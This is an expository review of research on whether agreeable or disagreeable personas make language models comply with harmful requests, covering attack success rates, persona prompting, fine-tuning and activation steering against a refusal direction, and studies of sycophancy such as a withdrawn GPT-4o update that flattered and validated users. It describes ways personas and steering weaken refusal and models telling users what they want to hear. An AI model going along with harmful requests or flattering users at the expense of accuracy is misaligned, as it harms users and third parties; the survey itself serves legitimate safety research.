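# Agreeable and Disagreeable Personas as Two Explanations of Harmful Compliance in Language Models

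## What refusal, personas and agreeableness mean in a language model

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word-piece after another. The assistant normally declines some requests, such as one for working instructions for a nerve agent, and researchers call this refusal. How readily a model refuses depends partly on its persona, the character or set of traits that a developer or user gives it. Companies give models personas for customer service, companionship and role-play, and a model that refuses a request as a neutral assistant may answer it in character.

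A kind persona and a hostile persona could each lead a model to answer a request it should refuse, though for opposite reasons, so it is not obvious which persona is riskier.

Under the pleasing explanation, an agreeable model complies because a warm, cooperative character avoids disappointing the user or creating a small conflict by refusing. Under the rule-rejecting explanation, a disagreeable model complies because a cold or hostile character has no regard for rules or for the people the answer might hurt. Both explanations borrow motives from human psychology, but when applied to a model they need only mean that its training text associates friendly language with giving people what they ask for, or callous language with indifference to harm.

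Cheung and Yang (2026) defend the pleasing explanation most clearly, in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They argue that warm replies and compliant replies occur together in ordinary dialogue, so training a model on warmth also makes it more compliant. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, make a similar argument about sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, describe the rule-rejecting explanation as the implicit view in safety research, where reckless and manipulative personas are considered dangerous and cooperative, rule-following ones safer. None of these papers treats the two explanations as rivals. Li and colleagues come closest, because they test both ends of agreeableness on the same models, but they ask whether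 the method of giving a model its persona changes which personas are dangerous. Refusal may also not lie on the agreeableness scale at all.

### Refusal and how researchers count it

A language model trained only to predict text does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Constitutional AI, which Cheung and Yang discuss, replaces the human labels with the model's own critiques and revisions under a written set of principles. Models with little of this training rarely refuse. One of Cheung and Yang's four models, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests before they trained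 it, which they attribute to minimal safety training. Human feedback can also work against refusal. Shah and colleagues point out that raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so the feedback may reward agreement as well as good conduct.

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, measure refusal by whether a model declines queries for harmful content such as misinformation, hate speech or help with a crime. (They varied the persona of the user; the personas at issue in the two explanations belong to the model.) Harmful compliance is the opposite outcome, in which the model gives the help that the harmful request asks for. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

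ASR = number of unsafe answers / number of harmful requests

A higher attack success rate is worse. The word "attack" comes from security research, but in persona experiments the attack is often a plain harmful question put to a model that is playing a character.

The results depend heavily on how answers are judged unsafe. Li and colleagues gave each persona about 380 harmful prompts from eight areas, including medicine, fraud and cybersecurity, and used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the answers. On a sample of 1,500 answers, Llama Guard 3 agreed with the majority of three automated judges 90.5% of the time, but it was one of the three, which somewhat inflates the agreement. Cheung and Yang used a cruder rule, counting an answer as a success for the attacker if it contained none of about 30 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". Under this rule, an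 evasive or meaningless reply without an apology counts as harmful, and a harmful reply that opens with an apology counts as a refusal.

The choice of judge can change the result a lot. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) scored the same batch of answers from a model with an altered persona using two judges, and the ASR was 7% with StrongREJECT and 42% with Llama Guard 3. More than half of the batch was incoherent or partly leaking text rather than refusal or real compliance, so they sort answers into refusal, bypass and degenerate instead of relying on one number. ASR figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and comparisons between personas within one paper are safer.

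### Agreeableness within the Big Five

The Big Five is the standard way to describe human personality. Psychologists found its five traits by looking for questionnaire answers that rise and fall together. The table takes its short definitions from *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) and its descriptions of the low end of each trait from *IROTE* (2025), a paper on eliciting human-like traits from models.

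| Trait | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative, curious | conventional, less imaginative |
| Conscientiousness | organised, self-disciplined, reliable | disorganised, unreliable |
| Extraversion | outgoing, energetic, assertive | reserved, cautious |
| Agreeableness | compassionate, cooperative, trusting, kind | irritable, sceptical, uncooperative |
| Neuroticism | prone to anxiety, anger or depression | resilient, stable |

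Each trait has six narrower facets. In their experiments, Li and colleagues describe an agreeable persona as sympathetic, kind, warm, cooperative, trusting and generous, and a disagreeable one as cold, unkind and harsh.

These word lists already favour one explanation or the other. *IROTE* lists "compliant" among the marks of high agreeableness, which comes close to making the pleasing explanation true by definition. Cheung and Yang describe low agreeableness as scepticism, directness and resistance to social pressure, and a character with those traits should refuse more. A cold, unkind and harsh character has no such reason to refuse, and less reason to protect anyone. Two experiments on "low agreeableness" may therefore have tested rather different characters.

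Carelessness about rules belongs more to low conscientiousness than to low agreeableness, but the personas that researchers build often combine the two. The Dark Triad is a set of three antagonistic traits: Machiavellianism (cold manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. Li and colleagues assign all three both low agreeableness and low conscientiousness, so we cannot tell from a high ASR for their narcissist which of the two was responsible. Their single-trait personas, which set one trait high or low and hold the other four at moderate, are better evidence on that point.

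### Three ways to give a model a persona

The simplest way to give a model a persona is system prompting, in which the experimenter describes the persona in the instructions that precede the conversation. Li and colleagues use a description of about 50 words that lists adjectives, states that the trait is notably high or low, and instructs the model to express the character consistently without mentioning it. Few-shot prompting, a stronger variant, adds sample exchanges in character.

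Fine-tuning can install a persona as well as refusal. The experimenter trains the model on dialogues that display the trait, and the persona then persists without a persona prompt. Most of this work uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The datasets can be small; Cheung and Yang used between 1,000 and about 3,200 examples.

Activation steering adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations while the model writes, without changing the prompt or the weights. This requires access to the model's internals, which is one reason the experiments use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

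Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, describe training as reliable but resource-intensive and prompting as brittle but light on resources, and suggest that steering might fall in between. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared the three methods on two small models, using a classifier to measure how far each trait moved on a scale from 0 to 1. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning raised the agreeableness score by 0.97, prompting with examples by 0.50 and steering by 0.44. On Llama-3-8B, prompting raised it by only 0.32, compared with 0.95 for fine-tuning. When a prompted persona leaves refusal unchanged, the reason may therefore be that the prompt changed the model's personality too little.

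### Trait vectors and the refusal direction

For each word-piece it processes, a model carries a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Steering relies on the finding that many traits correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of these lists.

To find the direction for agreeableness, Li and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair showed the high end of the trait and the other the low end, with the same topic, length and structure. They ran both through the model, recorded the activations at the last word-piece, and averaged the differences:

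v = (mean activation on high-trait text − mean activation on low-trait text), scaled to length 1

This v is the trait vector. To steer, they add it to the current activation h with a strength a:

h' = h + a·v

For the low end they use −v, so the disagreeable persona under steering is the exact opposite of the agreeable one, whereas under prompting each end has its own adjectives. Zhong and Li offer some support for using −v. They extracted separate vectors for opposed traits such as callous and supportive, and steering with the two vectors changed the text's hostility and emotional attunement in roughly mirror-image ways. These results concern tone, however, and refusal may not follow the same pattern.

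The value of a means little by itself. Li and colleagues mostly use 1.0 at eight layers at once, Zhong and Li use 3.0 at a single layer with a vector of a different length, and Frising and Balcells got gibberish above 0.4. Some vectors also work better than others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets and found that steering worked better where the two sets of activations were far apart relative to the scatter within each set (a correlation of 0.76). A trait vector made from muddled examples may push the model toward something other than the trait it is named after.

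Researchers find the refusal direction with the same arithmetic:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests), scaled to length 1

Zhong and Li used 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, following Arditi and colleagues' 2024 method. Since a safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, the refusal direction r should separate refusing from answering, but it may also reflect whether the topic is harmful. Cheung and Yang avoid this problem by comparing harmful requests that a model answered with harmful requests that it refused, which gives a compliance direction pointing the opposite way from r. However, they took the answered and refused labels from one Llama model and reused them for three other models.

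Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (|v| |r|)

The dot product v · r multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose activations had only two entries, with r = (0, 1) and an agreeableness vector v = (0.96, −0.28). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is 0.96 × 0 + (−0.28) × 1 = −0.28, an angle of about 106 degrees. Steering an activation h = (3, 5) towards agreeableness with strength 2 gives h + 2v = (4.92, 4.44). The part of the activation along r changes by −0.56, from 5 to 4.44, and this change is the strength times the cosine. Steering towards disagreeableness with the same strength gives h − 2v = (1.08, 5.56), which raises the part along r by 0.56.

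In this simple picture the two explanations exclude each other, because if adding v weakens refusal, adding −v must strengthen it. If a model refuses less in both cases, the cause must be something the cosine doesn't capture, such as later layers that respond to any large disturbance, or text that has stopped making sense. Measured cosines are also far from −1. Zhong and Li found −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B for a persona they built to be compliant, which is narrower than agreeable. These values are unlikely to be noise, since cosines with a random direction stayed below 0.045 in size.

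### Checking that the persona took hold

Researchers can't learn anything about agreeableness from a persona experiment if the model never became agreeable. One way to check is to use questionnaires from psychology. Shah and colleagues had models rate 40 statements about each character from 1 to 5, half of them worded in reverse, and converted the answers into a score between 0 and 1. Frising and Balcells used a 50-item questionnaire with fictional characters as personas. Llama 3.3 70B strongly agreed with the statement "I feel little concern for others" when playing Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, but disagreed when playing Tony Soprano.

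In the other common check, a second model reads the first model's output. Li and colleagues collected replies to 50 everyday prompts and had a judge model rate them on each trait from −2 to 2, relative to a neutral assistant. Of the steering strengths they tried, a = 1.0 best matched the effect of the prompts. That supports their comparison between methods, though the check covered only four personas, none of which varied agreeableness alone.

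Ratings of a model's free text are better evidence than its answers about itself, because those answers can change while its behaviour stays the same. When Frising and Balcells steered a model for extraversion, it chose different statements to describe itself, but the steering had little effect on its open-ended writing, and a character description in the prompt could override the steering.

Even when a persona changes a model's behaviour, the direction of the change may not be clear from the trait's name. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) put models with prompted personalities through a version of the Milgram experiment, in which an experimenter orders the subject to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. An agreeable subject might obey the experimenter out of cooperativeness or spare the learner out of sympathy. With the most agreeable prompt, GPT-4o stopped at an average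 shock level of 5.5, compared with 29.4 without a personality prompt and 33.9 with the least agreeable one. DeepSeek V3 shifted in the same direction but by less, and Llama 3.3 70B showed much less of an effect. The paper nonetheless concludes that all the models failed to align with their prompted personalities.

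## The case that agreeable models comply in order to please

The pleasing explanation begins with the fact that a harmful request comes from the user, the person whose approval chat models learn to win in training. From there the argument has four steps:

1. Answering a harmful request gives the user what they asked for, just as answering any other request does.
2. Refusing disappoints the user, which warm speakers in human writing tend to avoid.
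3. Training on human approval rewards agreement, so the trained model tends to go along with users, and safety training has to counteract that tendency when a request is harmful.
4. A warm or deferential persona strengthens the tendency to go along but adds nothing to the safety training, so the model should refuse less often.

The best-known evidence for the third step comes from a commercial product.

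### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that "aimed to please the user". Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is almost exactly the third step. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users rated it well in A/B tests,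 which compare two versions of a product on real users.

The ratings may not be the only cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI suggests that several changes combined to produce the sycophancy, though each looked beneficial alone. All of this is also OpenAI's account of its own product. The episode involved flattery and validation, so it supports the third step but doesn't show whether the model became more willing to help with a crime.

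### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested part of the fourth step by making models warmer while trying to keep everything else the same. They defined warmth as how much a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. They expected warmth to cause errors because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others.

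Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. The warmer style included expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", informal language and validation of the user's feelings. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. They measured warmth with a score that compares how likely a reply is to follow words like "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow words like "The stranger said". The score rose sharply for all five models, and human raters also found the new replies warmer.

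The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. Their error rate was higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, with an average of 7.43. The researchers then added a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

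Agreeing with the user accounts for only about 4 of those 11 points, because the warm models were already about 7 points worse on plain questions, where the user had offered no opinion to agree with. The effect of sadness is better evidence for the pleasing explanation. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points on the same question. When the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap shrank to 5.24 points.

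Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other causes. Warm replies were shorter, but error rates were still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. General knowledge and mathematics scores held steady, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test. In the most useful control, they fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' higher error rates. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

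However, the training data contained validating language, and the models may have learned directly from those examples to validate users. In that case, the sycophancy is only partly a side effect of friendliness.

### Agreeable personas and agreement with opinions

A warm style is only one part of agreeableness. Shah and colleagues tested agreeableness more directly by giving 13 small models 275 personas through system prompts. In each persona, the model responded to 4,950 opinions on topics such as ethics and politics, typically followed by "Don't you agree?". An answer scored 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for partly agreeing and 0 for disagreeing.

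In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B. Three of the other four showed weak or moderate negative correlations, including −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model in the experiment. The remaining model, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything in every persona.

The fourth step of the argument holds when personas are compared with each other, but often fails when they are compared with the default assistant. Llama 3.1 8B's average agreement score fell from 0.36 without a persona to 0.05 with one, and 99.3% of the personas scored clearly below the default. Most of the other models also agreed less when given a persona, though Gemma 3 1B's score rose from 0.37 to 0.59. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character gives the model something to follow besides the user's opinion. A kind persona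 may therefore make Llama agree more than a harsh one would, but still less than it does without a persona.

### Is agreeableness the trait behind sycophancy?

If sycophancy comes from agreeableness, the steering vectors for the two should point in similar directions. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) made a first attempt to check this in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*. They used HEXACO, a six-trait personality model that adds honesty-humility to rough counterparts of the Big Five (neuroticism becomes "emotionality"). For each trait and for sycophancy, they computed a steering vector from 200 contrasting pairs of texts. They measured the cosine similarity between the sycophancy vector and each trait vector in four small Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

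The sycophancy vector aligned most strongly with extraversion. It also had a notable relation to honesty-humility, but little or none to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. The honesty-humility result is odd because, in the standard description of that trait, *low* scorers flatter others to get what they want. Jain and colleagues think that modesty, one part of the trait, may be responsible.

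Their larger idea is that sycophancy has several possible recipes, each a sum of narrower trait vectors. One recipe, which they call deferential agreement, is:

v(deferential agreement) = v(flexibility) + v(sentimentality) − v(inquisitiveness)

In one proposed combination of traits, flexibility, a part of agreeableness, makes a speaker willing to compromise. Sentimentality makes the speaker responsive to the other person's feelings, and low inquisitiveness removes the urge to question what that person says. A second combination, status-conscious compliance, consists of patience, social self-esteem and low modesty, and should produce strategic flattery from a speaker who wants to be liked. All five proposed combinations include some part of agreeableness, but none consists of agreeableness alone.

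These recipes are hypotheses drawn from research on people. Jain and colleagues had not yet tested whether adding the combined vectors to a model made it more sycophantic, and they say their text pairs need more varied language to separate the traits. The cosine similarity between the sycophancy and extraversion vectors, for instance, might only reflect enthusiastic language in both sets of high-trait examples. So the result doesn't show that extraversion causes sycophancy, but it does count against equating sycophancy with agreeableness.

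### Requests that a model has reason to turn down

A model that agrees with an opinion gives up at most accuracy. Experiments in which the model must do something, or give up something else, are closer to harmful compliance.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models for medical text based on an obvious mistake, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B did best, rejecting 21. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain their compliance.

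When the researchers told the models they could reject a request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 and GPT-4 rejected 32, while the Llama models hardly changed. Adding a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs raised both GPT models to 47 rejections, with the correct reason each time. The models had the knowledge to object but did not use it by default, as the pleasing explanation would predict.

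We would expect the same compliance from a model that simply follows instructions. Chen and colleagues call the behaviour sycophancy because the models went along with a false belief implied in the request, but they did not vary warmth or any other trait. An ignorant question about painkillers also does not look like the requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of rejecting illogical requests, its rejection rate on a separate set of cancer drugs rose from 12% to 100%, although it complied with only 15 of 20 logical requests. A model can evidently learn to refuse a kind of request without anyone changing its personality.

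In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) varied personality in zero-sum negotiations over consumer products. A system prompt made the buyer and seller either both agreeable or both disagreeable. Agreeable GPT-4o agents reached a deal in 71% of negotiations, compared with 37% without a personality prompt. The agreeable prompt raised the deal rate from 18% to 26% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 31% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the paper elsewhere reports Claude's baseline as 40% and a significant effect of high agreeableness only for GPT-4o. Disagreeable agents almost never reached a deal.

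A higher deal rate is weak evidence of giving in, because two cooperative agents might find a fair price sooner. Keluskar and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from Huang and Hadfi (2024), who found that agreeable negotiating agents make concessions at a higher rate. In both conceding and harmful compliance, an agent gives up an aim set by one party under pressure from another. But a seller who accepts a low price doesn't break a rule or hurt a third party.

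The team tasks in the same paper suggest that prompting chat models to be agreeable may have limited effects because they already behave agreeably by default. When agents worked together on code without a personality prompt, 0% to 3% of their classified messages were disagreements. An agreeable prompt could hardly lower that figure, but a disagreeable prompt raised it to between 45% and 51% in three of the four models.

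### From agreeing with the user to helping with a crime

To fully support the explanation that models comply in order to please, an experiment has to make a model more agreeable and then measure whether it refuses fewer harmful requests. The table compares the studies on both points.

| Study | Did it vary warmth or agreeableness? | What could the model go along with? | Did it test refusal of openly harmful requests? |
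|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Yes, with prompted personas | A user's opinion | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes, mainly with fine-tuning | A user's false belief, or a harmful request | Yes, and found little change |
| Jain and colleagues | No, they compared vectors | Nothing, since they measured no behaviour | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | A request for false drug information | No |
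| Keluskar and colleagues | Yes, with prompted personas | Another agent's price | No |

Only Ibrahim and colleagues did both. Training models to be warm made them worse at contradicting users, but the warm and original models refused requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, at similar rates.

One possible reason is that correcting a false belief and refusing to help with a crime depend on different training. A model uses its general knowledge to correct a false belief, and perhaps nothing specifically protects that habit when the model's style changes. But developers specifically train models to refuse to help with crimes. The refusal direction may also be largely separate, since even Zhong and Li's compliant persona pointed only slightly against it.

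The training data may be another reason. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals among the conversations they rewrote, to avoid accidentally teaching the models to stop refusing. Refusals were one of six categories that they sampled equally. The warm models were therefore trained on friendly refusals, and the result shows that a model can be warm and still refuse. It does not show what happens when warm training data contains no refusals.

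The questions about conspiracy theories fall somewhere between testing refusal and testing correction. They tested whether a model would resist promoting disinformation, and the researchers counted a refusal as a correct answer. Warm models failed 5.4 points more often. Some of those failures may involve requests the models would otherwise have refused, but the total does not separate these from false claims they would otherwise have corrected. If warmth weakens refusal at all, it is more likely to do so on borderline requests like these than on openly criminal ones.

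*Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on the limits of training from human feedback, argues that sycophancy is helpfulness taken to an extreme and that the same tendency appears in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. For example, a model that refuses to give a recipe for napalm may give it when the prompt supplies a harmless reason for wanting it. Deception explains this example at least as well, because the invented reason makes the request look less harmful and could fool a model with no wish to please. Agreeableness might still matter through trust, since a persona that assumes good intentions has less reason to doubt the story. The model would then be complying out of credulity rather than deference, and a developer would have to deal with that differently.

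The more basic objection is that a kind character also has a reason to protect the victim. Agreeableness includes both sympathy and cooperativeness, and a harmful request brings them into conflict. The same conflict arose in the simulated Milgram experiment, where the most agreeable GPT-4o stopped early. HEXACO makes the conflict easier to see because it puts flexibility and patience under agreeableness but treats altruism as a separate scale.

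Ibrahim and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a warm style brings protective concern with it. Their warm models lost the most accuracy, relative to the originals, with users who said they were sad, and a wrong medical answer could hurt those users. The GPT-4o update also validated people in ways that OpenAI feared might harm their mental health. In both cases, though, the answers sounded supportive, which made the harm hard to see, whereas the harm is usually explicit in a request for help with a crime. None of these studies separates deference from sympathy. A better test would compare a persona that is deferential but unsympathetic with one that is sympathetic but willing to disagree. The pleasing explanation predicts that only the deferential persona will refuse less.

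## The case that disagreeable models comply because they reject rules

A request for help with a crime usually has a victim outside the conversation. Under the rule-rejecting explanation, a model refuses such a request because it writes as a considerate assistant, who would mind if the answer hurt someone. A prompt that makes the character cold and antagonistic removes that reason. It may also remove the character's respect for the rule against helping, since a character who despises other people is unlikely to value the norms that protect them. The prompt also tells the model to stay in character, and an apologetic refusal would break the role in a way that a callous answer would not.

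Chat models answer most requests by default and refuse only when they have a reason to. Indifference to the victim could therefore be enough for a disagreeable character to comply with a harmful request, even if it doesn't like the user or want to help.

Chat models also start out agreeable, so a disagreeable persona takes them further than an agreeable one does from the character that their safety training shaped. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, gave five models a 300-item personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 scored 4.13 for agreeableness without a persona, 4.92 with an agreeable one and 1.00 with a disagreeable one. The disagreeable prompt moved the score about four times as far as the agreeable one, and it also raised GPT-4.1's psychopathy score on a Dark Triad questionnaire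 from 1.33 to 4.56.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) examines the same association by starting with unsafe conduct and measuring personality. It reports personality test scores for a model called Combined Unsafe, with and without a specially trained word in its system prompt. With the word present, all three Dark Triad scores rose from low to near the top of the scale, and agreeableness and conscientiousness fell. We would expect this if models link unsafe conduct to an antagonistic character, but since several traits changed together, the result can't show that low agreeableness was responsible.

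### Moral judgement with a disagreeable prompt

Fitz and colleagues built each persona from a string of adjectives with "extremely" before every one. Their disagreeable character is extremely distrustful, immoral, dishonest, unkind, uncooperative and selfish, among other things. They tested the personas on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models, using these benchmarks:

- ETHICS, which has five parts on different kinds of moral judgement
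- TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions
- WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity
- MMLU, which covers general knowledge
- a sycophancy test, which counts how often a model changes its answer when the user disputes it

Low agreeableness harmed moral judgement more than low conscientiousness did in most of the models, although the paper stresses low conscientiousness and calls its effects catastrophic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the commonsense part of ETHICS, where models judge whether an action is clearly wrong.

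| Model | No persona | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 41.3 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 68.6 | 38.4 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0 | 59.6 | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.9 | 68.5 | 44.7 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 39.5 | 67.0 |

The disagreeable prompt cost every model between 20 and 32 points, and only GPT-4.1 did worse with low conscientiousness. The agreeable prompt changed the scores by less than 4 points in either direction. Since the questions have two possible answers, a model that guessed would get about 50%. All five disagreeable models scored below that, so they probably gave the opposite of the right answer fairly often, as a character who sees nothing wrong with hurting people would. (Answers in the wrong format could also have lowered the scores.)

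Low conscientiousness looks more like carelessness, at least in GPT-4.1. The prompt describes someone lazy, negligent and careless, and such a character gets many kinds of questions wrong. With this prompt, the model's MMLU score fell from 84.6% to 67.8% and its TruthfulQA score from 83.2% to 44.4%. With the disagreeable prompt, it still scored 83.8% on MMLU, so its moral errors under that prompt don't reflect a general loss of ability.

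Scores on the other parts of ETHICS suggest that indifference to harm explains these errors better than contempt for rules does. In the utilitarian part, a model judges which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it, and the disagreeable prompt lowered GPT-4.1's score by 19 points and DeepSeek-V3's by 24. On the deontology part, which covers duties and excuses for neglecting them, the two models lost only 1 and 2 points. The Llama models lost more on deontology, up to 12 points in the 8B version, though that model's general knowledge score also dropped by 11.

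Fitz and colleagues also combined low agreeableness with low conscientiousness and high neuroticism to imitate a Dark Triad character. GPT-4.1 with this persona scored 45.0% on the commonsense morality questions, slightly better than with low agreeableness alone, and the other four models also did better. The extra adjectives may have diluted the hostile ones.

The wording of the prompt weakens all of these results. A model that obeys an instruction to be "extremely immoral" will get moral questions wrong whether or not it is also unkind. The disagreeable prompt also lowered GPT-4.1's conscientiousness score from 4.05 to 2.68, so it did not isolate one trait. Fitz and colleagues checked whether their findings held when the prompt was reworded, but only for conscientiousness.

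More importantly, none of the benchmarks tests whether a model will help with anything harmful. ETHICS tests what a model will call wrong, and a model that says poisoning isn't wrong on a multiple-choice test might still refuse to explain how to poison someone. WMDP measures what a model knows. Fitz and colleagues treat careless personas' lower WMDP scores as a loss of safety, but a model that gets more of these questions wrong is, if anything, less useful to an attacker. The disagreeable prompt reduced accuracy on the biology questions by 1 to 6 points.

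### Hostile and prejudiced language

Disagreeable personas make models write more offensively. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with high and low versions of the six HEXACO personality traits. The models then continued 1,199 openings of web text from a set that readily draws toxic continuations. An automatic classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

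| Model | No persona | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.2% | 6.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.2% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.1% | 10.6% | 36.7% |

In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to finish a sentence about what the writer would think of anyone who criticised them. The agreeable version welcomed criticism as an opportunity for growth, and the classifier scored its response at 0.74% toxicity. The disagreeable version called the critic a fool, which scored 61.2%.

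Wang and colleagues also gave the models 29,246 questions about pairs of social groups, where the right answer was always that the text gave too little information. On their bias score, 0 means no bias and 100 means every answer follows the stereotype. Low agreeableness raised the average from 1.55 to 3.39 in GPT-4o-mini, from 1.50 to 6.41 in Llama and from −0.07 to 1.85 in Qwen. These changes are small, but they concern what the models concluded as well as how they spoke. High agreeableness lowered GPT-4o-mini's score to 0.54 but made little difference to the other two models.

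These results fit a character who thinks badly of other people. But HEXACO agreeableness runs from angry and critical to patient and forgiving, so hostile language is close to what low agreeableness means. The rule-rejecting explanation holds only if the disagreeable character stops protecting victims, and a bad temper doesn't imply that.

Low honesty-humility is closer to the character this explanation describes, since low scorers manipulate people and bend rules for personal gain. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, this persona was the most flattering. When GPT-4o-mini continued more neutral text about people and professions, the share of clearly positive replies rose from 34.5% without a persona to 92.0% with low honesty-humility. High agreeableness raised it only to 53.5%, and Wang and colleagues attribute the excessive compliments to low honesty-humility, not to high agreeableness.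 On openings that invite toxic replies, the low honesty-humility persona was no more toxic than the default in any of the three models, and it was clearly less toxic in Llama and Qwen. A toxicity classifier would therefore have missed this persona, even though it has perhaps the least regard for rules.

### Toxic tone and harmful help

A toxicity classifier detects insults, threats and slurs, so it can rate a refusal that calls the user an idiot as more toxic than a polite, accurate recipe for a poison. A persona can therefore make a model's language more toxic without making its answers more useful to a criminal, or vice versa.

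*The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of that opposite pattern. It uses the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. Wang and colleagues avoided the MBTI because psychologists have long criticised it. One of its four scales runs from "thinking" to "feeling", and the feeling end overlaps with agreeableness. The paper compares 16 fine-tuned versions of a Chinese 7B model, one for each type, and 16 of an English one. The versions further towards feeling produced less toxic text, but models with more feeling, extraversion and intuition were more susceptible to jailbreaks.

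If this pattern holds more widely, friendlier models are more likely to give harmful help, which favors the explanation that models comply to please over the one that they comply because they reject rules. But the evidence for the pattern is fairly weak. The models are small and old, and fine-tuning them for one personality type may have changed other things too. Their answers to the questionnaire also depended so much on the order of the options that Zhang, Liu and colleagues had to average 30 runs per model.

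Keluskar and colleagues' experiments with teams of agents are a clearer example of tone changing while the substance stays the same, although the task was harmless. Two Claude agents writing a multiplayer game together became openly abusive when given a disagreeable prompt. One called the other an "incompetent fool" and demanded that it repair a file. The agents still completed about as many milestones as agents without a personality prompt (a negligible standardised difference of 0.06).

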